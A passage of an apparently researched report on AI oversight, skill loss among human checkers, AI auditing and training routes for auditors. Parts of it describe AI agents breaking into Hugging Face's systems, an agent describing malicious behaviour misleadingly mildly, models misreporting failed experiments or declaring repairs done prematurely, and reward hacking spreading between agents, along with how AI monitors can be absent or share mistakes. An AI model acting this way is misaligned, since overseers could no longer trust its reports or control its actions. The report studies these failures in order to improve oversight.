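To find out whether agents had merely come to depend on the tool, the researchers looked at chats during outages, when it stopped making suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. Agents who had been using it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first had it. The longer they had used it before the outage, the faster they were, which suggests that they had learned something. The gain appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* cites agents' performance during the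 outages as a sign that the tool did not deskill the workforce.

The outage evidence is weaker than the main result. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have had different problems at those times. The researchers could measure only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem, and an agent can close a chat quickly by giving a wrong answer. Agents who followed the suggestions may also have already been keener to learn.

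These agents apparently learned, unlike many of the programmers, because they remained responsible for every conversation and saw at once how the customer reacted when they tried a suggestion. This is close to the practice with feedback that Bainbridge thought people needed. The tool normally made no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents followed only 38% of the suggestions it did make. Before they had the tool, their training had consisted of brief weekly sessions with managers, who often told them to be faster without explaining how.

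The study is good evidence that an AI adviser can train beginners in first-tier work. It doesn't show what happens when AI handles the chat and a person approves it afterwards, or whether the agents could recognise a bad suggestion. The most experienced agents gave slightly worse service with the tool, yet they followed its suggestions more over time.

### When attention drifts

To measure attention, Casner and colleagues asked their pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Inattention might have weakened their skills over the years, but weaker pilots might also be more inclined to daydream. Casner told Inside Science that the problem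 gets worse as automation becomes more capable.

Wandering attention does not always lead to errors. The same pilots held their course and altitude just as well when their minds wandered during ordinary flying, and they noticed almost every instrument fault. But they knew that researchers were testing them, so they had more reason to expect a fault than an analyst reading the 200th correct diagnosis of the week has to expect a wrong one.

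Expecting help may reduce effort. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support, and another in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found a related problem among customer-service agents who handle several chats at once. Weaker agents became faster and better with AI, but the best fifth spent more time away from each chat in its later stages and replied more slowly. Their customers gave lower ratings and came back more often with the same problem.

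People also struggle to tell good advice from bad even when they are paying attention. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond cite an analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better, people must have rejected some of its correct answers or added errors. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes, even if the reviewer is fresh and well trained.

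### Can practice at checking replace practice at doing?

Overseers don't need every skill their predecessors had. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their quiz partly because programmers can easily look up the exact wording of a command. They expect people who supervise AI to need debugging, code reading and an understanding of how the software works. At the bank, an overseer has to notice that the fraud detector is blocking too many payments, compare its records with an independent source, find the changed country codes and decide what to do in the meantime. The pilots were good at noticing problems but less reliable at the steps that followed.

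Overseers are useful in the cases that the AI gets wrong, and average results can hide how well they handle those cases. Suppose a bank analyst working alone finds the cause of 80 out of 100 faults. An AI finds 95, and the analyst, checking its answers, finds four of the remaining five, so together they find 99. Years later, the analyst is out of practice and finds only one of the five. Together they still find 96, far more than the 80 the analyst once found alone, so the bank's managers may see no problem. But the number of unexplained faults has risen from one to four.

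For some purposes this would be a good trade-off. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that a person working with an AI is often more capable than the person was before, even if the person has become less capable alone. The trade-off is worse when the four missed faults are the expensive ones, or when the AI fails altogether and the analyst has to deal with all 100.

Checking an AI's work could preserve some of these skills. Programmers who used AI kept up best in reading code, which they had still been doing. The two who questioned the AI about its code until they understood it got the highest scores, though two people are too few to prove much. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their navigation skills by actively following what the computer does, and the pilots who kept their minds on the flight made fewer errors. But the researchers doubt whether people can keep paying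 such close attention when a system seldom fails.

Reviewers practise finding faults only when there are faults to find:

Mistakes caught per week = answers checked × AI's error rate × share of errors the reviewer spots

If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who checks 100 of its diagnoses a week and spots 80% of the errors catches four a week. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the reviewer catches one every two or three weeks. With less practice, the reviewer may also spot a smaller share of the errors. Reviewers may not learn from the errors they miss, because they don't always find out about them. A security analyst, for example, may never hear that an alert was wrongly closed.

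A bank could help its analysts keep the skill to catch the AI's mistakes by having them diagnose some faults before they see its answer, then compare the two. The analysts would practice the whole skill of diagnosis and find out when they were wrong, but the bank would lose some of the time it bought AI to save. Having them only approve the AI's answers takes much less time, but probably preserves much less of their skill.

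The case for learning by checking is even weaker for beginners. Bainbridge observed that people can monitor a complex process only if they know how it should behave, and the older supervisors knew this because they had run it themselves. An experienced analyst can check the AI's diagnosis against similar faults they have seen, but a recruit who has only approved diagnoses has mostly the AI's own answers to go by.

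## Where will the people who audit AI systems come from?

An AI auditor has to find faults in a system that other people built and run. A recruit who has only approved an AI's diagnoses could not do this, so auditors need to have learned the skills elsewhere. No single job teaches all of them, and some jobs that teach part of what auditors need are hiring fewer beginners.

### What an AI audit involves

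In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how outsiders could audit the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They want auditors to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Much the same steps apply to a smaller system, such as the bank's fraud detector.

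The auditor begins by setting criteria that can be tested. An auditor can test the claim that the bank's detector blocks fewer than one good payment in 1,000, whichever supplier forwards the payment, but a claim that it "rarely" blocks good payments is too vague to test.

The auditor needs access to the payment records, the model, its logs and the staff who look after it. Developers worry about leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to a few auditors under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Auditors also have to know what to ask for. One who didn't know that outside companies forward some of the payments wouldn't request those companies' records.

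Testing the system takes statistics. If the detector wrongly blocks a share p of good payments, the chance of checking n random ones and finding no mistakes is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the auditor needs a sample large enough to push that chance down to 5%, which works out at:

Payments to check, if none turns out to be a mistake ≈ 3 ÷ p

To show that the system makes a mistake on no more than one in 1,000 good payments, the auditor must check about 3,000 of them without finding a mistake. Showing this separately for each of 40 suppliers takes about 120,000 payments. Even then, the auditor can't tell from a sample of last year's payments what will happen if a supplier changes its country codes next month. The auditor has to think of that possibility and test it.

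When a test fails, the auditor traces the failure through the logs, as the bank's analyst and administrator did. The bank will also hand over its own test results, and the auditor has to judge them by asking who chose the test cases, whether anyone left out the failures, and whether managers acted on what the tests found. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation because a company can cause harm with a sound model if it guards the model badly or makes poor decisions about safety.

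Finally, the auditor reports what the tests covered and how far readers can rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not feasible yet. An audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks, so each report should list its assumptions and expire when any of them stops being true. A report on the fraud detector that assumed two-letter country codes would have expired the night the supplier switched to three-letter codes.

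The table matches each stage with the skills it needs and some of the jobs in which people now learn them.

| Stage | Skills | Where people learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Turning a vague claim or legal duty into something testable | Software testing, compliance, financial audit |
| Gaining access | Knowing which records and people to ask for, handling secrets | Financial audit, security analysis |
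| Testing the system | Statistics, programming, inventing cases that might break it | Data analysis, software testing, AI research |
| Tracing failures | Reading logs, ruling out causes | Security analysis, system administration, software development |
| Judging evidence | Noticing what is missing, knowing which errors do harm | Financial audit, research, specialist fields such as medicine |
| Reporting | Claiming no more than the evidence supports, resisting pressure | Financial audit, law, research |

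In most of these jobs, beginners do the simplest version of the task. A junior security analyst reads logs to sort alerts, and a trainee accountant checks a sample of invoices against the books. Specialist knowledge takes longer to learn. A team auditing software that reads medical scans needs someone who knows which missed growths are dangerous, and doctors learn that by treating patients.

An audit team can pool these skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an organisation that lacks the expertise subcontract or form a consortium.

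### Three investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they worked.

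The investigation was narrower than an audit because the investigators had no standard to judge OpenAI against. They had seven agreed questions, such as which models took part and what instructions the agents had received. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and asked for one of the questions. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies would help.

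The investigators needed three visits to get complete records. For the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that misses anything the keywords don't match. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI gave them a broader one, which brought the total to about 1,300.

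To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Financial auditors use the same method when they pick delivery notes at random and check that each sale appears in the accounts.

The records also had faults. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. About 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries, so the investigators could not simply trust the logs. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how OpenAI had put the data together. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

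Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described plainly malicious behaviour so mildly that its account was misleading. The investigators expect that they missed other errors. They were able to doubt a plausible summary because they knew how such agents behave, and they could hardly have learned that from reading other summaries.

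An experienced security analyst could have done part of this work, such as rebuilding the timeline and testing the logs, but interpreting the agents' reasoning required people who study AI models. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

The investigators were technically skilled but not fully independent. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR said the report notes any important removals. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but it stands by the conclusions. Financial auditors who depend on a client for next year's work face a similar pressure and have to learn to handle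 it.

Investigations like this could become much more common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to examine the most serious ones in depth, including how training produced the behaviour, a question the six days at OpenAI did not cover.

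### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Only a handful of companies are likely to meet both conditions. Annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

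Several of the law's requirements resemble those for financial audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and assess the developer's internal controls, but must also have technical expertise in AI safety. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give auditors everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor's report must describe how far the developer complied and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026).

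Demand for technical auditors depends largely on what auditors take compliance to mean. The audit covers the developer's duties concerning its safety framework, the document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. An accounting firm could check much of this by reading documents and interviewing staff. But if the developer promises in its framework to test every new model for dangerous abilities, only someone who can test models will know whether its tests were any good. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". If that happened, demand for technical auditors would stay low regardless of the law's provisions on expertise.

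Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that California and New York do not require audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the two states ask large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire one. Both states do require developers to report critical safety incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, while New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. To meet a 72-hour deadline, a developer needs its own staff who can quickly work out what happened.

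The European Union's AI Act affects many more organisations. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

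The Act also requires a "conformity assessment" before high-risk systems go on sale. Developers of lending and benefits systems can do this assessment themselves, although Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes it as external. For those systems, the law therefore creates more work for overseers and in-house assessors than for independent auditors.

### How many auditors are there?

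US official job statistics do not count AI auditors as a separate occupation. They would group them with security analysts, software testers, accountants or compliance officers, depending on their job titles, so nobody can tell from the statistics whether the number of AI auditors is growing.

Surveys of people who work on AI governance are the nearest substitute for data on AI auditors. Governance includes writing policies, keeping lists of a company's AI systems and assessing their risks, and many people who do it have never tested a model. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) draws on a survey by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, of more than 670 people in 45 countries. Most teams were small. Half of AI governance professionals typically worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal departments, and only 8% of respondents said their organisation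 was recruiting for governance roles. Companies tended to give the work to existing staff first and then hire managers, while smaller organisations were likely to start with senior generalists.

The survey found some sign of a shortage, but its size is unclear because the share of respondents who had trouble finding qualified AI professionals is 31% in the report's chart and 23.5% in its summary. A lack of understanding of AI was a more common problem, at 49%. The answers date from spring 2024, before any of the three US state laws had passed, so demand may have grown since.

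Many of these people come from privacy teams, which may be getting smaller. ISACA, an association for technology auditors and risk managers, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its 2026 report. The median team had five people, down from eight a year earlier, though a different mix of respondents could explain part of the drop. In the IAPP survey, 59% of privacy teams had also gained responsibility for AI governance, so a smaller team may now have more to do.

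These surveys show where companies find people to write and apply AI policies, but not how many people could do what the three investigators did at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues want the number of audit providers to grow quickly without losing quality, and propose an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialisms. The programme would also produce the first useful count of qualified auditors, since it would have to record who had qualified and in what.

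### Fewer trainees at the large audit firms

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, are an obvious source of AI auditors. They train thousands of graduates a year, knowing that many will leave. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) explains that the firms accept this because former trainees rise to senior posts at other companies, which then become clients. This gives the firms a reason, missing from Becker's theory, to pay for general training that also benefits other employers.

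In Britain, the four firms' combined intake of graduates and apprentices fell from 6,500 in 2023 to 5,400 in 2025, a drop of 17%, according to Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions*. The decline was slowing by then. PwC's British firm took on about 1,300 young people in 2026, roughly as many as the year before. *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Marco Amitrano, blames economic instability and low investment rather than AI, and expects hiring across the sector to recover. Amitrano has an interest in reassuring applicants, but PwC's steady intake is hard to reconcile with a recruitment freeze caused by AI.

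PwC's American firm plans a longer decline. According to an internal presentation, it would cut annual hiring of junior associates in tax and assurance by about a third, from 3,242 in 2025 to 2,197 in 2028. Entrepreneur's *A Big 4 Firm Is Cutting Back on Entry-Level Hiring* reports that PwC confirmed the reduction and attributed it to technology and low staff turnover. Management Consulted's *PwC Entry-Level Recruiting To Slow* reports that audit hiring would fall the most, by 39%, and that the firm was also moving work abroad.

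If staff stay longer, a firm can hire fewer beginners and keep as many experienced people as before. Other employers lose out because they rely on recruiting the people who leave. Ward-Brennan notes that graduates at the Big Four are moving on more slowly after their training. A new AI audit company that hopes to recruit them may find fewer available long before the Big Four run short of experienced staff.

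The firms are also changing what trainees do. Thomas Mackenzie, who heads audit technology at KPMG, expects "next to no human beings" to be doing routine audit testing there within two to three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (2026). PwC's British firm says a trainee already does what a senior associate did three to five years ago, The Irish Times reported in *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026). ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026) describes how Deloitte redesigned its three-year audit training in England and Wales from September 2026 so that graduates would learn faster. The first group will not finish until 2029, so it is too early to know whether people who skip most of the routine testing can still recognise a suspicious record.

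Some changes in hiring at accounting firms could help AI auditing. PwC's American firm is hiring fewer accountants than two years ago but more data scientists, engineers and machine-learning specialists, according to The Next Web's *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants*. A team of these specialists and financial auditors would have most of the skills in the table. In Australia, the Big Four accounting firms are recruiting more graduates from subjects other than accounting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Big Four Look Beyond Accountants to AI-Empowered Grads* (2026). An industry body there expects a shortage of 6,000 accountants by 2030, largely because degrees are expensive.

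### A few experts or a wide base?

One argument against worrying is that audits of leading developers might need few people. If the Illinois law covers ten developers and each audit occupies 30 people all year, the audits would need 300 people. The United States has about 380,000 security analysts and software testers, so roughly one in 1,270 of them would be enough, even without any accountants or researchers. Employers could cut junior hiring by a fifth for decades and still leave more than enough people to choose from.

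Not all of today's experts came up through junior support or security work. The METR investigation relied on AI safety researchers, and universities and research groups can train more of them without relying on entry-level help desk or alert-monitoring jobs. Senior engineers at AI companies could also become auditors, since they already know how developers build and test models.

Recruiting those engineers is difficult, however, because AI companies want the same people and can usually pay more. Brundage and colleagues also propose a waiting period for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, to protect the auditor's independence. A stricter rule would leave auditors with fewer recently experienced people to hire. Developers also may not want much more outside auditing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents several of them, holds that outside assessments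 can complement but not replace a company's own safety work.

Far more auditors would be needed if audits spread from developers to the organisations that use AI. An audit of the company that built a language model cannot show whether a hospital's version of it gives safe advice to its patients. Suppose 50,000 banks, hospitals and public bodies each commissioned a yearly audit that took four people one month. They would need nearly 17,000 full-time auditors, over 50 times as many as in the first example. Research groups could not supply that many. Most would have to come from security, testing, data analysis, accounting and medicine, and they would need to know how the organisations they audit work in practice.

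At that scale, training junior staff matters a great deal, because today's senior staff in those fields were juniors ten or twenty years ago. PwC's smaller 2028 intake in America would normally produce its managers in the mid-2030s. If demand for auditors rises at about the same time, the firms could be short of people for both financial and AI audits.

No law yet requires auditing on that scale, and the 50,000 is only an illustration. The near-term shortage is therefore likely to be of people who know AI models deeply and are independent of the companies that build them. Hiring more beginners at help desks would do little to relieve it. A shortage of ordinary auditors is a slower risk and depends on how widely governments and customers demand audits. The career histories of people who already audit AI systems would make that risk easier to judge. If most of them began by sorting alerts,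 testing software or checking invoices, research posts alone are unlikely to replace that experience.

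## Could AI do the overseeing, or could people be trained another way?

A shortage of overseers would matter much less if AI could watch and repair other AI systems, or if people could learn the work without the junior jobs that used to teach it. AI already repairs some software faults without help, but it often stops too early, and a second AI that checks the first may make the same mistakes. People can be trained in other ways, but somebody has to pay them before they can do much useful work, and another employer can still hire them afterwards.

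### Can AI repair a live system?

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models on 20 faults in running software, including an online shop and a workplace chat service. Each agent had an hour. A repair counted only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, and the agent left protected data and unrelated settings alone.

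OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding in about 64% of attempts at its best setting. Models are improving quickly at this. Averaged over all settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 36% of attempts and the later Opus 5.5 in 54%.

The agent carried out every step of the correct repair in 55% of attempts, but 41% of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the system had recovered, often because the fault had left damage such as duplicate records. In most of the others, the agent did something unsafe, such as setting a limit correctly and then raising it too far. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference. At the bank, an agent that declared success too early might translate the new country codes, see the alarms stop and close the case while thousands of customers' cards were still blocked.

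*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with about 60 faults in an hour and around six active at any time. Agents had to work out which alerts in a stream belonged together. The best method grouped the alerts correctly for 78% of faults and found the cause of 49%, but no method repaired more than 2.4% in time. A simple rule-based program with no language model came second overall.

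This test probably understates what AI can do. Tian and colleagues used fairly cheap models, removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and deliberately set a faster pace than a normal hour's work. Human engineers did not take the test, and they might have struggled too. Tian and colleagues report that the best agents fix up to 78.5% of faults on *SREGym* (2026), where agents face one fault at a time.

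In one direct comparison, DBA-Bench, which Fu and colleagues cite, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

Companies that run large computer systems already use AI repair agents. *Diviner* (2026) covers several thousand incidents at one operator. When engineers used the AI, the typical incident took about a third as long to bring under control as when they didn't, but engineers' effort was only about 15% lower. The two groups of incidents may have differed in other ways, but if both figures hold, AI shortens outages much more than it reduces the need for engineers.

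Another operator went further and let AI resolve familiar incidents on its own. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that the AI was about a hundred times faster than the old process and freed engineers to work on new kinds of failure. But *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the research, warns that every such report comes from the operator that built the agent, and that nobody has independently replicated the results.

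Engineers get faster with experience because they recognise faults they have seen before. Current repair agents start each incident from scratch, according to *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026). Written playbooks can partly make up for this, and the network operator used them to record what only its senior engineers had known. But someone has to understand a new kind of failure before anyone can write a playbook for it.

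### Should AI act without asking?

Employers save the most labour by letting an AI agent act alone, because an agent that waits for approval needs people to give it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared the two approaches in a simulation of 73 attacks on a computer network. In the automatic version, the AI isolated a machine or user when it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts it judged harmless, and passed the rest to a person.

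| | A person reviews every alert | AI acts when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain an attack | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The AI cut human reviews by 92% and acted faster, but it contained about half as many attacks because it dismissed some of the alerts that the attacks had triggered. It also took about two mistaken actions a day, such as cutting off an engineer who was dealing with an incident. The test covered only one model in one simulation, and a better model would miss fewer attacks. For now, the results support automatic action only where the AI is very confident and a mistake would do little harm.

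### AI that watches AI

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are already the main oversight of the agents that AI developers use internally. It calls for independent evaluators to work inside these companies and test whether the monitors cover every agent and would catch one that went rogue.

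A monitor can help only if it is running and somebody responds. OpenAI reported that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the monitor was not running at the time.

Anthropic has Claude check its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger checking system flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The method's false-alarm rate was 1%, so a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Claude gives each conversation a priority score to help human reviewers choose what to read first.

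Most monitors read what a model writes, including its reasoning. Lindsey explains that this approach may become less effective because newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood (*Technical primer*, 2026).

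AI has done better at finding weaknesses in safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and hundreds of people have taken part. For its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, it set a goal of building an automated method that would find at least as much as all those people combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October 2026. Anthropic itself judged whether the goal was met, but the result suggests that AI can replace a lot of human testing when success is easy to recognise.

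### When the checker shares the mistake

A second AI can catch only mistakes it does not share with the first. Suppose one AI diagnoses the bank's faults and another checks its answers. If both rely on the country field in the payment records, both will wrongly conclude that the payments are foreign. Buying the second AI from a different company may not help, because it would read the same faulty records.

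A simple formula shows how much this matters:

Mistakes left = mistakes made × (s + (1 − s) × m^n)

Here, s is the share of mistakes that no AI checker can detect, m is the share of the remaining mistakes that each checker misses, and n is the number of checkers. The table assumes that the first AI gets 50 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong and that each checker independently misses 10% of the mistakes it could detect.

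| AI checkers | Mistakes left if none are shared | Mistakes left if 40% are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 20.03 |

If 40% of the mistakes are shared, 20 wrong diagnoses get through however many AI checkers the bank adds. A person who spots only half of all mistakes, but is equally likely to spot the shared ones, would cut the 23 left by the first checker to about 12. The person would be a worse checker overall than the second AI but would remove more of the remaining mistakes. This would be expensive, because the person would have to read over 950 correct diagnoses to find those 11 or so mistakes.

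The person adds this much only if they judge differently from the AI. An analyst who learned the job by reading the AI's answers may miss the same problems the AI misses. A different kind of automatic check could also help, such as a program that compares each payment's country code with the shop's registered address.

The 40% figure is invented, but there is reason to expect some overlap. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this bias would be poor at judging between its own diagnosis and an analyst's.

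An earlier round of the same tests produced a mistake that another AI might easily accept. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a checker that read only the write-up would have seen nothing wrong.

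#### Cheating that spreads

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Cheating still spread, as 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat, although the record marked nearly all the cheats as rejected.

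Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after a second. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test every time it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results may differ for other kinds of work. The agents were also doing the work rather than checking it. But the formula above assumes that checkers make their remaining mistakes independently, and agents that can see one another's work may not.

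### What people would still do

If AI checkers keep improving, employers will need fewer people to read alerts and approve repairs. Suppose the bank has 1,000 faults a week, each taking a person an hour. If AI handles 90% of them and the rest take four hours each, the bank needs 400 hours of human work instead of 1,000. If AI handles 99% and the remaining ten take eight hours each, it needs 80 hours, the work of two full-time people.

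A team of two could not cover nights and holidays, and it would have no easy faults to train a successor on. Banks might share a larger team through an outside company, which would also see more faults than any one bank. But that team might not keep up if the same AI failed at several banks on the same day.

Somebody also has to find out how often the AI and its checker are both wrong. The bank can't learn this from how often they agree, because they also agree when they make the same mistake. It needs independent evidence, such as a call to the supplier or an analyst's diagnosis of a random sample of faults. AI could eventually gather much of this evidence too, and the bank would then need people mainly to decide what counts as a failure. Blocking fewer good payments lets more fraud through, and the bank's managers have to choose between the two and take responsibility for the result.

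Using more AI could also create more faults to repair. *SREGym* cites reports that AI-written code contains 1.7 times as many defects as code written by people. If the amount of software grows faster than AI's ability to repair it, employers could need more engineers even if AI handles most faults.

### The cost of a trainee

The people who remain would need to be experts, and they would need somewhere to learn. In *AI and Challenges in Workforce Development* (2026), the cybersecurity specialist Phil Venables argues that companies should develop judgment deliberately instead of relying on years of low-level work to produce it. He describes two professional services firms that were automating their junior work. One knew that this might leave it short of experienced people but was doing little about it. The other saw a threat to its long-term survival and was introducing new kinds of apprenticeship.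 Venables thinks the first may run badly short of skilled people within three to five years, though it is too early to know.

Any replacement for the old junior jobs has to cover this cost:

Cost of a trainee = pay + teaching − value of the trainee's work

The table uses invented figures for one year.

| | Pay | Teaching | Value of work | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |
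| AI does the routine work | $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| AI also does half the teaching | $50,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

If a trained analyst earns the bank $10,000 a year more than they cost, the bank recovers its spending in one year in the first case, five in the second and four in the third. A longer wait gives rivals more time to hire the analyst away, so better teaching solves only part of the problem.

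#### AI tutors

Venables wants companies to build coaching into the AI tools that staff already use. A bank's diagnostic software could, for example, prompt a trainee to say what they would check next before it showed its own answer. This would be cheap for an employer that already pays for the software, since it would mainly take up the trainee's time.

AI tutoring has better evidence behind it than any of the other proposals. Customer-support agents whose AI suggested replies appear to have learned from it, and school students whose AI gave hints instead of answers did no worse in their exam than students without AI. But neither study followed people long enough to show whether they could find an unfamiliar fault on their own. AI tutoring also can't stop other employers from poaching trainees, although it reduces what the bank loses when one leaves.

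#### Simulated faults

Systems that researchers have built to test repair agents could also train people. Tian and colleagues have a catalogue of 700 faults with known causes, which they can introduce into working software repeatedly and in the same order. A trainee could try to find a fault's cause, see the right answer and try again. The trainee could break things without harming customers and encounter more serious faults in a month than in years of ordinary work.

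Somebody has to build exercises with realistic faults, but many employers or colleges could then share them. Public money or an industry body could pay for this, since one bank has little reason to build exercises for its rivals' recruits. Sharing would make general training cheaper, so employers would still have trained staff poached but would lose less when it happened. A bank could also recreate its own past faults, such as the one with the country codes, and would have more reason to pay for those exercises itself because some of what they teach is useful only at that bank.

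Neither benchmark tested whether people learn from it. The airline pilots who practised puzzling faults did no better than the others, so exercises would need to vary, and trainees should not know in advance whether anything is wrong.

#### Supervised residencies

Hospitals train new doctors by having them treat patients under supervision and giving them harder cases as they improve. A bank could train analysts the same way. A trainee would investigate a real fault alongside an experienced analyst, who would let the trainee lead but step in before a mistake reached customers.

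Residencies would teach tacit knowledge that a simulator leaves out, such as which supplier is careless. In one study, young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues later wrote better code, which gives the idea some support, but the study did not test residencies. Residencies would be expensive because they use the time of experts who are already in short supply.

If employers pay for the training, residents can leave as soon as they qualify. A contract could make them repay part of the cost, but this might put off people who can't afford the risk. The US government helps to pay for doctors' residencies through Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people. With similar public funding, a bank would no longer lose its own money when another employer poached a resident, and the country would still have the trained analyst.

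#### Practice without AI

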